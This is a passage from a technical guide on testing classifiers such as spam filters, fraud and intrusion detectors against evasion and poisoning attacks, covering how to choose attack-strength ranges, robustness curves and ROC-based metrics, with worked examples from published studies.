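| 0.7 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.606 |
| 1.0 | 0.427 | 0.572 | 0.606 |

The SVM trained for the extreme attack has the same accuracy, 60.6 per cent, at every attack strength. This almost certainly means that it labels every page spam, whatever the page contains, and that 60.6 per cent of the pages are spam. It still has the highest accuracy at f = 1.0, the strongest attack, so a designer who tested only at that strength would have chosen it.

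### Spacing the values

Because the FN rate under the best attack never falls as d_MAX grows, its value between two tested strengths lies between the two measured rates. If a filter misses 20 per cent of spam at four changed words and 60 per cent at eight, it misses between 20 and 60 per cent at six. The designer can start with a coarse set, such as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and add values wherever the rate rises by enough between two strengths to affect the choice of classifier. Doubling the strength works well for this first set because the designer often doesn't know whether the classifier will fail at 3 changes or at 300.

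The distance also restricts which values are worth testing. With a Hamming distance, only whole numbers matter. If the distance is a cost in money, the result can change only at budgets where the attacker can afford another modification. In the payment example of Kireev and colleagues, the attacker could afford no new modifications between 30 cents and $20, so tests at $1, $5 and $10 would all give the same result.

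The spacing between strength values matters most when each strength needs its own run, as with a fixed-budget attack on a neural network. With a minimum-norm attack, the designer chooses these values only for reporting.

### What the attacker can afford

Basing the upper end on the attacker's means makes the result describe attackers who might exist. This works well when modifying a sample costs money. A fraudster will not spend $300 on disguising a payment worth $200, so a cost-weighted distance gives d_MAX a natural limit.

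Since attackers' tools improve, the designer should test attacks somewhat stronger than those estimated to be practical today. A more basic difficulty is that larger modifications may take no more effort. A spammer's script can misspell a hundred words as easily as ten, so effort sets hardly any upper limit on word changes in spam.

### Where the sample loses its malicious function

A spammer who replaces the whole advertisement gets the email delivered but sells nothing. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a loss of malicious utility. Their example is a thief with a stolen credit card who imitates a normal purchase and so must spend less than the card allows.

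They turn the idea into a limit for each feature. Let x be the original value, t the legitimate value that the attacker is aiming for, and s the largest share of the way from x to t that the attacker may move. Then

s = C_ξ (1 − C_δ |t − x| / (|x| + |t|)),

where C_ξ and C_δ lie between 0 and 1. A higher C_ξ or a lower C_δ allows a more aggressive attack. With both at 1, a thief who wants to spend $1,000 and imitates a $200 purchase may move 1 − 800/1,200, or a third of the way, down to $733. A thief who starts at $300 may move 80 per cent of the way, down to $220. The formula thus permits a smaller share of a larger change.

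The limit also depends on where zero is. If the designer standardises the amounts, $1,000 might become +1 and $200 might become −1. The formula then gives s = 0, so the thief can't change the amount. This limit therefore makes sense only for features with a meaningful zero.

In principle, the best upper end for attack strength in a security test is the point where the malicious sample stops working, since an attacker has no reason to go further, but this point is hard to find. At f = 1.0 in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the modified sample is an exact copy of a legitimate feature vector, so it has presumably lost its malicious function, but the designer can't tell from the model whether this happened at 0.5 or at 0.9. To find out, the designer has to test real objects, for example by running modified malware or asking people whether they can still understand the offer in a modified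 email.

The type of change matters as well as the number. Hiding 20 words can make an advertisement unreadable, while adding 20 ordinary words below it does little harm, so a separate cap on hidden words is better than a lower d_MAX for all changes. Hiding the same number of words does more damage to a short email than to a long one, so the cap may have to be a share of the email's words.

### Where the true label changes

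Handwritten digits have no malicious function to lose, but a large enough modification turns a 3 into a 5. An ordinary robustness test still uses "3" as the correct label, so it counts a correct output of "5" as a failure and a mistaken output of "3" as a success. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such mistakes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for modifications that change the label people give but not the label the classifier gives.

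They took 100 test digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. For each digit, a program searched for the nearest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it within a fixed limit. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled modified and unmodified digits. A modification counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

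| Limit | Label changed, by program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 of the brightness range | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 of the brightness range | 37% | 88% |

They also tested a network mathematically proven to keep the correct test label for at least 87 per cent of the digits under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program had modified at this strength, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but keeping the original label is often wrong at a strength of 0.4 because people no longer see the same digit.

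Training for robustness made networks more likely to ignore real differences between the classes. On digits modified at strength 0.3 and given a new label by people, an ordinary network agreed with the new label in 33 per cent of cases, while a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3 never did. If a designer sets the upper end of the range too high, the classifier that does best there may therefore be one that ignores these differences.

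Tramèr and colleagues call for choosing the limits more carefully, but they also show why no single value can be exactly right. The smallest change that alters the true label differs from sample to sample, and even for one sample, a change that preserves the label can be larger than a change in another direction that alters it. A distance that always placed samples of the same class closer together than samples of different classes would solve the classification task itself. The designer can only choose a d_MAX at which few modified samples change their true label, and measure how many do.

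Later studies confirm that this has to be measured with people. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that the earlier program does not determine the new labels correctly and used human labels instead. It also found that training on both kinds of adversarial example at once made models relatively robust to both, so the conflict between them may be less severe than the first results suggested.

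The problem also occurs at strengths that researchers had considered harmless. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best network at this limit and asked people to label images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10 per cent of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so human accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. Their network reached 74 per cent, about 16 percentage points below human accuracy and 26 below perfect accuracy. The human study was small, and the images came from attacks on a robust network, which earlier work had found more likely to fool people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same effect on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without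 giving a rate.

Attacks on text have a similar problem. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), graduate students labelled 250 sentences, a third of them unmodified. Their accuracy was 85 per cent on the unmodified sentences and 74 per cent on the attacked ones. In 47 per cent of cases, the attack had either changed the sentence so much that it was easy to detect or failed to preserve the label. The combined figure doesn't show how often the label changed, but a classifier would be very unlikely to score 100 per cent on such a test.

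Mixing in unmodified samples, as that study did, separates the effect of the attack from people's ordinary mistakes. If the limit depends on visibility, the designer can instead ask people whether a sample has been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes such a survey, in which 330 people each judged 50 images at various strengths. As an example of a highly perturbed image, they were first shown one at 8/255, a strength that is treated as imperceptible in benchmarks.

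In spam filtering, a modified email often loses its function and its true label at the same attack strength, because an email that no longer advertises anything is no longer spam. People who label modified emails can then check both at once. Beyond that strength, an evasion test has little meaning, but the classifier may still make the opposite mistake and give the old label to an object that has become something else. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large modifications that leave the predicted label unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small modifications carries over to them.

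### The distance between the classes

The designer can also derive a limit from the data without asking anyone. If two samples of different classes are a distance D apart and the attacker may move each by more than D/2, both can end up at the same point, and no classifier can label that point correctly for both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if samples of different classes are always at least 2r apart. They prove that a classifier with perfect accuracy under every attack up to r then exists. With two classes, it gives each point the label of the nearer class, using the score

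f(x) = (dist(x, legitimate) − dist(x, malicious)) / 2r,

where dist is the distance to the nearest possible sample of the class. On a malicious sample, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving by r changes each distance by at most r and therefore f by at most 1, so the score can't become negative.

They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in four datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

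| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

All the usual strengths are below half the smallest distance between classes, so overlap between the classes in the collected data can't explain why networks fail at these strengths. But the smallest distance is sensitive to a few bad samples. SVHN contains a very noisy image and a duplicated image with conflicting labels, which makes the distance zero. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to obtain the figure in the table. They also removed duplicates and noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

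A finite dataset can't show how close the classes are, because new samples can only reduce the smallest distance between them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that closer pairs must at least be rare. Their argument is reasonable for collected images but not for images made by an attacker. On MNIST, half the smallest distance is 0.369, yet people gave a different label to 21 to 26 per cent of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had modified by only 0.3. The dataset did not include these ambiguous digits. Half the class distance is therefore too high an upper limit for the attack strength.

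The theorem also doesn't show how to obtain the robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists, but where it is easy to learn an accurate classifier from data and hard to learn a robust one. If a classifier fails below the limit, a better one is therefore possible in principle, but the designer may not have been able to train it.

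Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, avoid the sensitivity to single samples. They find all pairs of samples from different classes that the attacker can move to the same point, then select the largest possible set of these pairs in which no sample appears twice. Under attack, every classifier gets at least one sample of each pair wrong, so if the set contains M pairs among n samples, no classifier can have an attacked accuracy above 1 − M/n. They calculate this bound for different strengths and use it to choose ε for their experiments.

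Suppose malicious samples have the values 0.50, 0.62 and 0.90 on a single feature, and legitimate ones have 0.10, 0.40 and 0.58. If the attacker can move every sample by 0.06, the samples at 0.50 and 0.40 can meet, and so can those at 0.62 and 0.58. The samples at 0.50 and 0.58 can also meet, but each is already in a pair. At most two pairs can be formed without reusing a sample, so no classifier can get more than four of the six samples right under this attack.

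In basic spam filtering or malware detection, the attacker moves only malicious samples, so two samples conflict only if their full distance, rather than half of it, is within d_MAX. In the example, only 0.62 and 0.58 are close enough, so the bound rises to five out of six. Using the image formula for a spam filter would halve the range unnecessarily.

### When every candidate fails

The range can stop at the strength where every candidate classifier misses nearly all malicious samples, because higher strengths can't help the designer choose between them. Finding this upper limit takes only a short trial run and no knowledge of the attacker. For example, the spam filters of Biggio and colleagues failed completely at 30 to 50 changed words.

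The designer has to know what value the chosen performance measure takes when the classifier misses every malicious sample. Accuracy doesn't fall to zero if the attack changes only malicious samples, because the classifier can still label legitimate ones correctly. The Spambase emails are 39.4 per cent spam, so a filter that misses all the spam and makes no other mistakes has an accuracy of 0.606. On these emails, all the SVMs of Zhou and colleagues had accuracies between 0.57 and 0.60 at f = 1.0.

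This works well as a stopping rule, but the strength it gives has no meaning outside the comparison. Adding a more robust candidate extends the range, and so does using a weak attack. That strength may also be far beyond the point where the samples lose their function, in which case the designer should stop earlier, even if some candidates still differ.

### The convention of a benchmark

Designers can compare their results with published ones if they use the same attack strength. For CIFAR-10, the public ranking RobustBench lists networks by their accuracy at 8/255, so readers can see that Bartoldson and colleagues' network, at 74 per cent, beat the previous best by three points.

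The conventional strength is not based on a particular attacker, and some images attacked at this strength no longer fit their labels. Testing only at this strength can also hide differences between networks, as it did for the two that Siedel and colleagues compared. The designer should include the conventional strength in the range but test other values too.

### Choosing the strength from a target success rate

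Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, propose choosing the strength automatically. They define the success rate of the attack as

η(ε) = 1 − AdvAcc(ε) / Acc,

where Acc is the accuracy on unmodified samples and AdvAcc(ε) is the accuracy under an attack of strength ε. If the clean accuracy is 0.90 and the attacked accuracy is 0.45, then η = 1 − 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. The attack has succeeded on half the samples that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly. The designer sets a target η* and looks for the ε that reaches it.

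For the formula to work, AdvAcc must count only samples that the classifier labels correctly both before and under attack. The paper's written definition counts every sample whose predicted label doesn't change, including those the classifier mislabelled from the start. The success rate would then be negative for a classifier with an accuracy of 0.6 whose predictions stay the same under attack for 70 per cent of samples.

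The search has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary random forest, with no defence, as a reference model.
2. For a trial value of ε, determine for each test sample whether any change within ε fools the forest. An exact solver can decide this for trees.
3. Compute η(ε) and use it to estimate a better ε.
4. Repeat until η(ε) is close to the target or ε stops changing.

Gerlach and colleagues set η* to 0.1, arguing that detectors are likely to flag large modifications and that robust training should help most against small ones. They then used the resulting ε as an ℓ∞ limit to compare eight methods of training tree ensembles on six datasets. The table shows accuracy under attack, both for an ordinary random forest and as a range over all the methods that finished. The η values follow from the reported median accuracies of the ordinary forests.

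| Dataset | Chosen ε | Ordinary forest: clean → attacked | Its η | Attacked accuracy, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.97 → 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.77–0.88 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.80–0.92 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.50–0.72 |
| Adult (incomes) | 0.0033 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.41–0.60 |
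| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0.00015 | 0.77 → 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03–0.78 |

The chosen strengths differ by a factor of about 400, so a fixed set such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have been useless for most of these datasets. Vos and Verwer had already used the matching bound to choose strengths. Gerlach and colleagues overlook this when they write that, as far as they know, researchers had chosen such values arbitrarily.

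An obvious objection is that the procedure fits the strength to a classifier rather than to the attacker. The limit of 0.00015 for payments is the strength at which one kind of forest started to fail, and nothing about fraud makes it the right one. A different reference model would have given a different test. On three of the four datasets for which Gerlach and colleagues plot the results, deeper forests led to a smaller ε, so a more fragile reference model makes the test easier for every method.

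The reply is that a comparison needs a strength at which the methods differ, and that the same ε applies to all of them. The results support this for the payments, where accuracy under attack ranged from 0.03 to 0.78, but not for the income data, where every method scored between 0.81 and 0.85. When the ordinary forests were trained again for the comparison, the attack's success rate η was also far from the target of 0.1, ranging from 0.01 to 0.87. The new forests had settings chosen partly for robustness, which may explain the low rates but can't explain the high rate for the payments. Perhaps the rate there jumps at a tiny ε because many payments lie very close to a threshold in the trees, so that no strength gives exactly 10 per cent.

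The method therefore helps place values inside the range, but it can't justify the upper end. A designer can look for the strengths at which a reference classifier reaches η = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which puts test points where performance is changing.

When an attack changes only malicious samples, the formula should use the share of malicious samples the classifier catches, 1 − FN, in place of accuracy. If 1 per cent of payments are fraudulent, even an attack that gets all of them through lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, so η would never reach 0.1.

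### Strengths that are not distances

Attack strength doesn't always measure how far a sample has moved. In the intrusion detection study by Biggio and colleagues, which simulates a poisoning attack, the strength is p_max, the share of attack samples in the training data. The same questions arise when choosing its values.

The detector is a one-class SVM trained only on supposedly normal web packets, and it raises an alarm when a packet deviates from them. It represents each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. The designer has to choose the kernel parameter γ, which controls how closely the model fits individual training packets. Before the planned intrusions, the attacker adds packets with the same byte frequencies to the training traffic. The attacker can create these packets by shuffling the bytes of an intrusion packet, which makes it harmless without changing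 the frequencies.

Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets from one day plus the inserted ones. They tested it on 20,000 legitimate packets from the next day and 205 malicious ones. The attack samples were copies of the feature vectors of these 205 packets. They measured performance by the same partial area under the ROC curve as in the spam tests.

Without an attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. As p_max increased, performance with γ = 0.5 dropped suddenly and was already worse than with γ = 0.01 at about 1 per cent. Performance with γ = 0.01 barely changed until p_max exceeded 30 per cent, and then declined only slightly. A large γ makes the model form a narrow peak around every training packet, including the inserted ones, so later intrusions with the same byte frequencies look normal. The inserted packets have less influence when γ is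 small because the model is smoother.

The upper limit of 50 per cent excludes attackers who supply most of the training data, but the spacing near zero matters more. Testing only at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent would show that γ = 0.5 fails, but not that 1 per cent is enough to make it fail. Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer considers it unrealistic for an attacker to insert more than 1 per cent. They could not have given this advice without testing near that value.

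The share also doesn't show how much work the attack takes. To make up a share p of the training set, the attacker has to insert 20,000 × p/(1 − p) packets, which is about 200 for 1 per cent, 8,600 for 30 per cent and 20,000 for 50 per cent. Reporting the number of packets along with the share helps the reader judge whether an attacker could insert that many.

Other attacks have hardly any intermediate strengths. Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks on a system that checks a face and a fingerprint, giving the impostor a perfect fake of one of them. At a setting that normally accepts 0.1 per cent of impostors, the system accepted 10 per cent of those with a fake face and about 70 per cent of those with a fake fingerprint. The strength of such an attack is the list of faked traits, so the designer has to test each combination instead of choosing values on a scale. A finer scale would require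 a model of imperfect fakes.

### Strength values for a word-based spam filter

Suppose a designer wants to compare a linear spam filter with a random forest. Both use features that record whether each word is present, and the distance is the number of words hidden or inserted. The exact procedure gives the linear filter's results at every strength, but the attack on the forest needs a separate run for each value. The measurements in this example are invented.

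Effort does not limit the attack strength, because the spammer uses a script. The designer therefore tests whether modified emails still get their offer across. The designer applies A(x) to 50 spam emails at strengths of 20, 30 and 40 words, and volunteers read the results mixed with unmodified emails. The volunteers can still say what is on offer in 90 per cent of the emails at 30 words but in only 60 per cent at 40, so the designer sets the upper end of the range at 30.

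Next, the designer checks the distance between the classes. Only 2 per cent of spam emails are within 30 words of any legitimate email in the collection. At strengths of up to 30 words, therefore, only a small part of the failures on these spam emails could occur because an attacked email has the same feature vector as a legitimate one.

To choose the intermediate values, the designer runs the attack on the linear filter with a separate set of validation emails. The filter catches 95 per cent of unmodified spam. At 3 words, it catches 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 per cent, which corresponds to a success rate of η = 0.1. The attack reaches η = 0.5 at 9 words and η = 0.9 at 22. The designer fixes the list of strengths before testing either candidate on the final test set, since otherwise the designer could easily report only the strengths at which the preferred filter performs better.

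| d_MAX | Reason |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives the ordinary test result and the cost of any defence |
| 1 | Exposes a filter that depends on a single word |
| 3 | The linear filter loses a tenth of the spam it normally catches |
| 6 | Fills the gap between 3 and 9, where the FN rate rises by 38 percentage points |
| 9 | The linear filter loses half |
| 15 | Fills the gap between 9 and 22, where the rate rises by another 38 points |
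| 22 | The linear filter loses nine-tenths, so a more robust forest should stand out |
| 30 | The most changes at which readers still understand nearly all the offers |
| 60 | Checks the attack only and stays out of the comparison |

At 60 words, most of the modified emails would be useless to a spammer. If the forest still catches much of the spam at that strength, the attack may be too weak, and the designer should recheck it before accepting the forest's results at lower strengths.

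## Running the simulation and reading the robustness curve

After choosing the attack function and the strength values, the designer can run the test. Each classifier needs to be trained only once per data split, because an evasion attack doesn't change the trained classifier.

### The test procedure

1. Split the labelled samples into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train every candidate classifier on the unmodified training set. If the test uses a fixed threshold, set it on unmodified validation samples, for example so that the classifier flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones.
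3. For each candidate and each value of d_MAX, apply A(x) to every malicious test sample. Leave the legitimate test samples alone.
4. Measure the candidate's performance on the modified malicious samples and the legitimate ones together.
5. Repeat the steps on other splits and average the results at each strength.

The designer has to build a separate attack function for each candidate classifier, since the words that do most damage to one filter may hardly affect another. The designer should also use the same test emails for all of them, so that any difference between their curves comes from the classifiers.

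The 2014 framework of Biggio and colleagues allows any number of train-test splits, made by cross-validation or a similar method. Their spam study used a single chronological split. A designer can get several splits and still respect the order of the emails by training on one period, testing on the next, and then moving both periods forward.

The framework fills the test set by random draws. For each sample, it draws a class and whether the attacker has modified the sample, then picks one from the matching pool, with replacement. This is useful when attackers modify only some samples. When they modify every spam email, the draws only add noise, because 10,000 draws from 10,000 emails leave out about 37 per cent of them and repeat others. Using each email once avoids this. A designer who draws at random should keep the same draws for every strength, or the curve may rise and fall by chance.

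### Error rate at one threshold or area under the ROC curve

For any threshold t, let TP(t) be the share of malicious samples with g(x) ≥ t and FP(t) the share of legitimate samples with g(x) ≥ t. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TP(t), which equals 1 − FN(t), against FP(t) for all values of t.

The designer can read off one point of this curve, such as the FN rate where the FP rate is 1 per cent, or summarise a stretch of it. The spam studies of Biggio and colleagues use the area for FP rates up to 10 per cent:

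AUC10% = ∫ TP dFP, for FP from 0 to 0.1.

Dividing this area by 0.1 gives the average share of spam caught over that range, so an area of 0.08 means the filter catches 80 per cent of spam on average. A filter that flags emails at random has an area of 0.005.

The average can hide a large difference at the threshold users will have. Suppose one filter catches 95.1 per cent of spam at every FP rate, and another catches 60 per cent at FP rates below 1 per cent and 99 per cent above that. Both score 0.0951, since 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 99 = 95.1. But at an FP rate of 0.5 per cent, the first misses 4.9 per cent of spam and the second misses 40 per cent. About half of the area also comes from FP rates between 5 and 10 per cent, which few email users would accept. The area is useful for comparing filters before anyone has chosen a threshold, but once the threshold is known, the FN rate at that threshold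 is more informative.

The legitimate samples alone determine the threshold for each FP rate, so a stronger attack lowers the ROC curve without moving the thresholds. When AUC10% reaches zero, the filter catches no modified spam emails, even at the threshold where it flags 10 per cent of legitimate mail.

### Ensembles that look the same without an attack

In 2010, Biggio and colleagues tested whether combining linear classifiers makes them harder to evade. They built some ensembles with the random subspace method and others with bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the training emails. An average of linear classifiers is also linear, so the exact greedy attack works on the ensembles too.

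The researchers expected the ensembles to spread the weights more evenly, as Kolcz and Teo had recommended. To measure this, let F(k) be the sum of the k largest absolute weights divided by the sum of all n of them. The evenness is

E = 2 (n − Σ F(k)) / (n − 1), with the sum over k = 1, …, n.

This E differs from the measure that Demontis and colleagues used. It is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal in size. For the filter in the earlier example, with weights (3, 2, −2.5, −1, 0.5), E is 0.64.

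The experiment covered 38 text classifiers with 20,000 word features: one logistic regression classifier, one SVM, and 18 ensembles of each type. The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members, trained on different shares of the features or emails. The ensemble results are averages over five runs, because the ensembles are built randomly.

| Text classifier | AUC10%, no attack | Evenness E | Under the optimal attack |
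|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single | 0.0994 | 0.309 | – |
| Logistic regression, bagging | 0.0996–0.0997 | 0.330–0.346 | More robust than the single classifier |
| Logistic regression, random subspaces | 0.0996 | 0.258–0.342 | Slightly more robust, except with 5 members |
| SVM, single | 0.0993 | 0.233 | – |
| SVM, bagging | 0.0995–0.0997 | 0.252–0.274 | More robust than the single classifier |
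| SVM, random subspaces | 0.0992–0.0994 | 0.192–0.251 | No more robust |

Without an attack, all 38 scores lie between 0.0992 and 0.0997, a difference of half a percentage point in the average share of spam caught, so the designer has almost no reason to prefer one classifier over another. The curves separate as the attack grows stronger, and the scores of classifiers with more even weights mostly fall more slowly.

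Weight evenness does not predict the robustness curve reliably enough to replace the test. Some random subspace ensembles of SVMs had slightly more even weights than the single SVM but were no harder to evade. The same was true of the five-member logistic regression ensemble in which each member was trained on 80 per cent of the features. Its evenness was 0.325, against 0.309 for the single classifier.

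The study then repeated the experiment using SpamAssassin's tests as features, where the choice matters more. It used the 549 tests whose outcome varied across the emails. Nine of them depend on SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier and separate spam from legitimate mail much better than the rest.

| Weights for SpamAssassin's tests | AUC10%, no attack | Evenness E |
|---|---|---|
| Default, adjusted by hand | 0.0974 | 0.601 |
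| Logistic regression, single | 0.0984 | 0.200 |
| Logistic regression, bagging | 0.0977–0.0983 | 0.190–0.206 |
| Logistic regression, random subspaces | 0.0971–0.0983 | 0.213–0.287 |
| SVM, single | 0.0983 | 0.147 |
| SVM, bagging | 0.0983–0.0985 | 0.126–0.162 |
| SVM, random subspaces | 0.0952–0.0982 | 0.177–0.434 |

On clean data, the default weights were among the worst, catching about one percentage point less spam on average than either single classifier. Under the optimal attack, they were much more robust than both single classifiers and all the bagged ensembles. The random subspace ensembles matched the default weights at high strengths and sometimes beat them.

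This ranking depended on how much the attacker knew. When Biggio and colleagues partly shuffled the order in which the attacker tries the features, the single classifiers were about as robust as the default weights. When the order was completely random, they were more robust. A designer who had simulated only an ignorant attacker, who tries features at random, would have replaced the default weights with ones that an informed attacker can defeat much more easily.

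A likely reason is that uneven weights are dangerous only if the attacker can find the large ones. An attacker who knows the weights starts with the nine important tests, while one who goes through all 549 tests in random order reaches the first of them at place 55 on average. Among the text classifiers, too, random subspaces helped the SVM only against the random attack.

Biggio and colleagues tentatively conclude that random subspaces work better when a few features dominate, as in SpamAssassin, because ensemble members that are not given those features have to rely on others. Bagging gives every member all the features, so it does less to reduce dependence on the dominant ones, but it worked better for text classifiers, whose weights were already more even. The researchers could not clearly explain how the size of the ensemble or of the subsets affects the result. The simulated SpamAssassin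 attack may also be unrealistic, because it switches tests separately, which a spammer could hardly do with nine tests that all depend on one text classifier.

### Eight spam filters with the same accuracy

In their 2014 study, Biggio and colleagues treated the choice of a filter as a design problem. The designer chooses between a linear SVM and logistic regression, and uses 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features, which makes eight models. Biggio and colleagues trained these models on the first 10,000 emails of TREC 2007, tested them on the next 10,000, and ran the optimal attack under the spam scenario described earlier.

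All eight models performed very similarly without an attack, however many words they used. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates and reached zero at 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the model. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every strength above zero, and Biggio and colleagues recommend it.

This kind of result is the easiest to use because one curve lies above all the others, so the designer doesn't need to know how many words a real spammer would change. The extra robustness also comes with no loss of accuracy, which was not true of the default SpamAssassin weights. This model would have been hard to justify with ordinary testing alone, because a smaller filter with 1,000 words does as well on unmodified email.

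The study does not explain why the model with the most words did best. Perhaps a larger vocabulary lets the classifier spread its weight over more words, but the SVM used the same vocabulary and did worse. The SVM may have spread its weight less evenly, as the 2010 study found when it compared a single SVM with logistic regression. The result comes from one split of one collection, so another designer should repeat the test on their own emails instead of adopting the winning model.

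### The area above the FN curve is a mean distance

When the curves are less clear-cut, readers may want a single number for each classifier. One such number has a simple meaning because, with a fixed threshold and an optimal attack, the FN rate at strength d, written FN(d), is the share of malicious samples with d_min(x) ≤ d.

Suppose distances are whole numbers, such as counts of changed words. An email with d_min = 2 is caught at strengths 0 and 1 and passes at all higher ones, so the number of strengths at which the filter catches an email equals its d_min. Averaging over all malicious samples gives

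mean d_min = Σ (1 − FN(d)), with the sum over d = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum of the detection rates at all strengths is thus the average number of changes a malicious sample needs to evade the filter. Samples that the filter misses without any attack count as zero. For real-valued distances, an integral replaces the sum.

If the sum stops at strength D, it gives the mean of the smaller of d_min and D + 1, so every sample that needs more than D changes counts as D + 1. This cutoff is unavoidable when the permitted changes can never get some samples past the filter, because their d_min is infinite and so is the full mean. The identity also requires the best attack, because a weak one overestimates the distances and therefore the mean.

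Biggio and colleagues had already proposed this mean as a measure of robustness in 2009. They defined a classifier's hardness of evasion as the expected minimum number of features an attacker has to modify to evade it. It can therefore be read from the robustness curve, if the curve continues until the filter misses every malicious sample.

They used it to compare two ways of combining SpamAssassin's tests: a single linear SVM over all the tests, and an ensemble whose members each used a separate part of them. The ensemble flagged an email if any member did, so a spammer had to evade every member that would flag the email. The built-in text classifier was one of the members. The results come from 55,419 TREC 2007 emails that were not used in training.

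| Classifier | FP rate | FN rate, no attack | Hardness of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 0.61% | 3.63% | 1.37 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.62% | 5.20% | 3.01 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.97% | 5.69% | 3.25 |

The ensemble of three more than doubled the number of changes at nearly the same FP rate, but missed more unmodified spam. The comparison in the last row is less fair to the smaller classifiers because the ensemble of ten flagged more legitimate emails, and a filter that flags more readily is usually harder to evade.

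The area identity shows how fragile the single SVM was. The detection rates at all strengths add up to 1.37, of which the rate without an attack contributes 0.96. The other strengths together contribute only 0.41, so a single change lets at least 59 per cent of the spam through. These are changes to SpamAssassin's tests, though, and switching off a test that depends on the text classifier may require changing many words.

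Biggio and colleagues report the same advantage for the ensemble in a simplified mathematical model, but their formulas seem to give the opposite result. The model has 300 independent features of equal weight, each present in 25 per cent of spam and 15 per cent of legitimate emails, so a typical spam email contains 75. A single classifier that flags emails with 60 or more features has an FP rate of about 1 per cent, and the spammer has to remove 75 − 60 + 1 = 16 features to evade it. In an ensemble of three, each member sees 100 features. Even if each member flags emails with as few as 23 of these, which raises the overall FP rate above 6 per cent, the spammer has to remove only about 11 features on average.

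Since splitting up the features does not explain why the real ensemble is harder to evade, the advantage probably comes from the unequal weights. In a single classifier, a few strong features can outweigh the rest, so it fails when they are lost. In the ensemble, members that don't use those features can still flag the email.

### When two curves cross

You also can't always tell from a mean which attacks a classifier withstands. For example, two new classifiers, A and B, are each tested on ten malicious samples. For A, three samples have d_min = 2 and seven have d_min = 6. For B, all ten have d_min = 4. The table shows the share of samples caught at each strength and their running total.

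| d_MAX | A: caught | B: caught | A: total so far | B: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Over strengths 0 to 3, classifier B has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.4 for A. Over strengths 0 to 6, A has the higher mean, 4.8 against 4.0 for B. The ranking reverses only because the upper end of the range changed. Although A has the higher mean over the full range, it is the worse choice against an attacker who can make two or three changes.

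Real curves can cross more than once. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that, for any two sets of strengths that do not overlap, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error throughout the first set and the other has the lower error throughout the second. A designer who tests such a pair at a single strength can therefore make either classifier look better by choosing that strength. The proof uses specially constructed data, so it does not show how often curves cross in practice. In the 2014 spam study, the best model outperformed the others at every strength.

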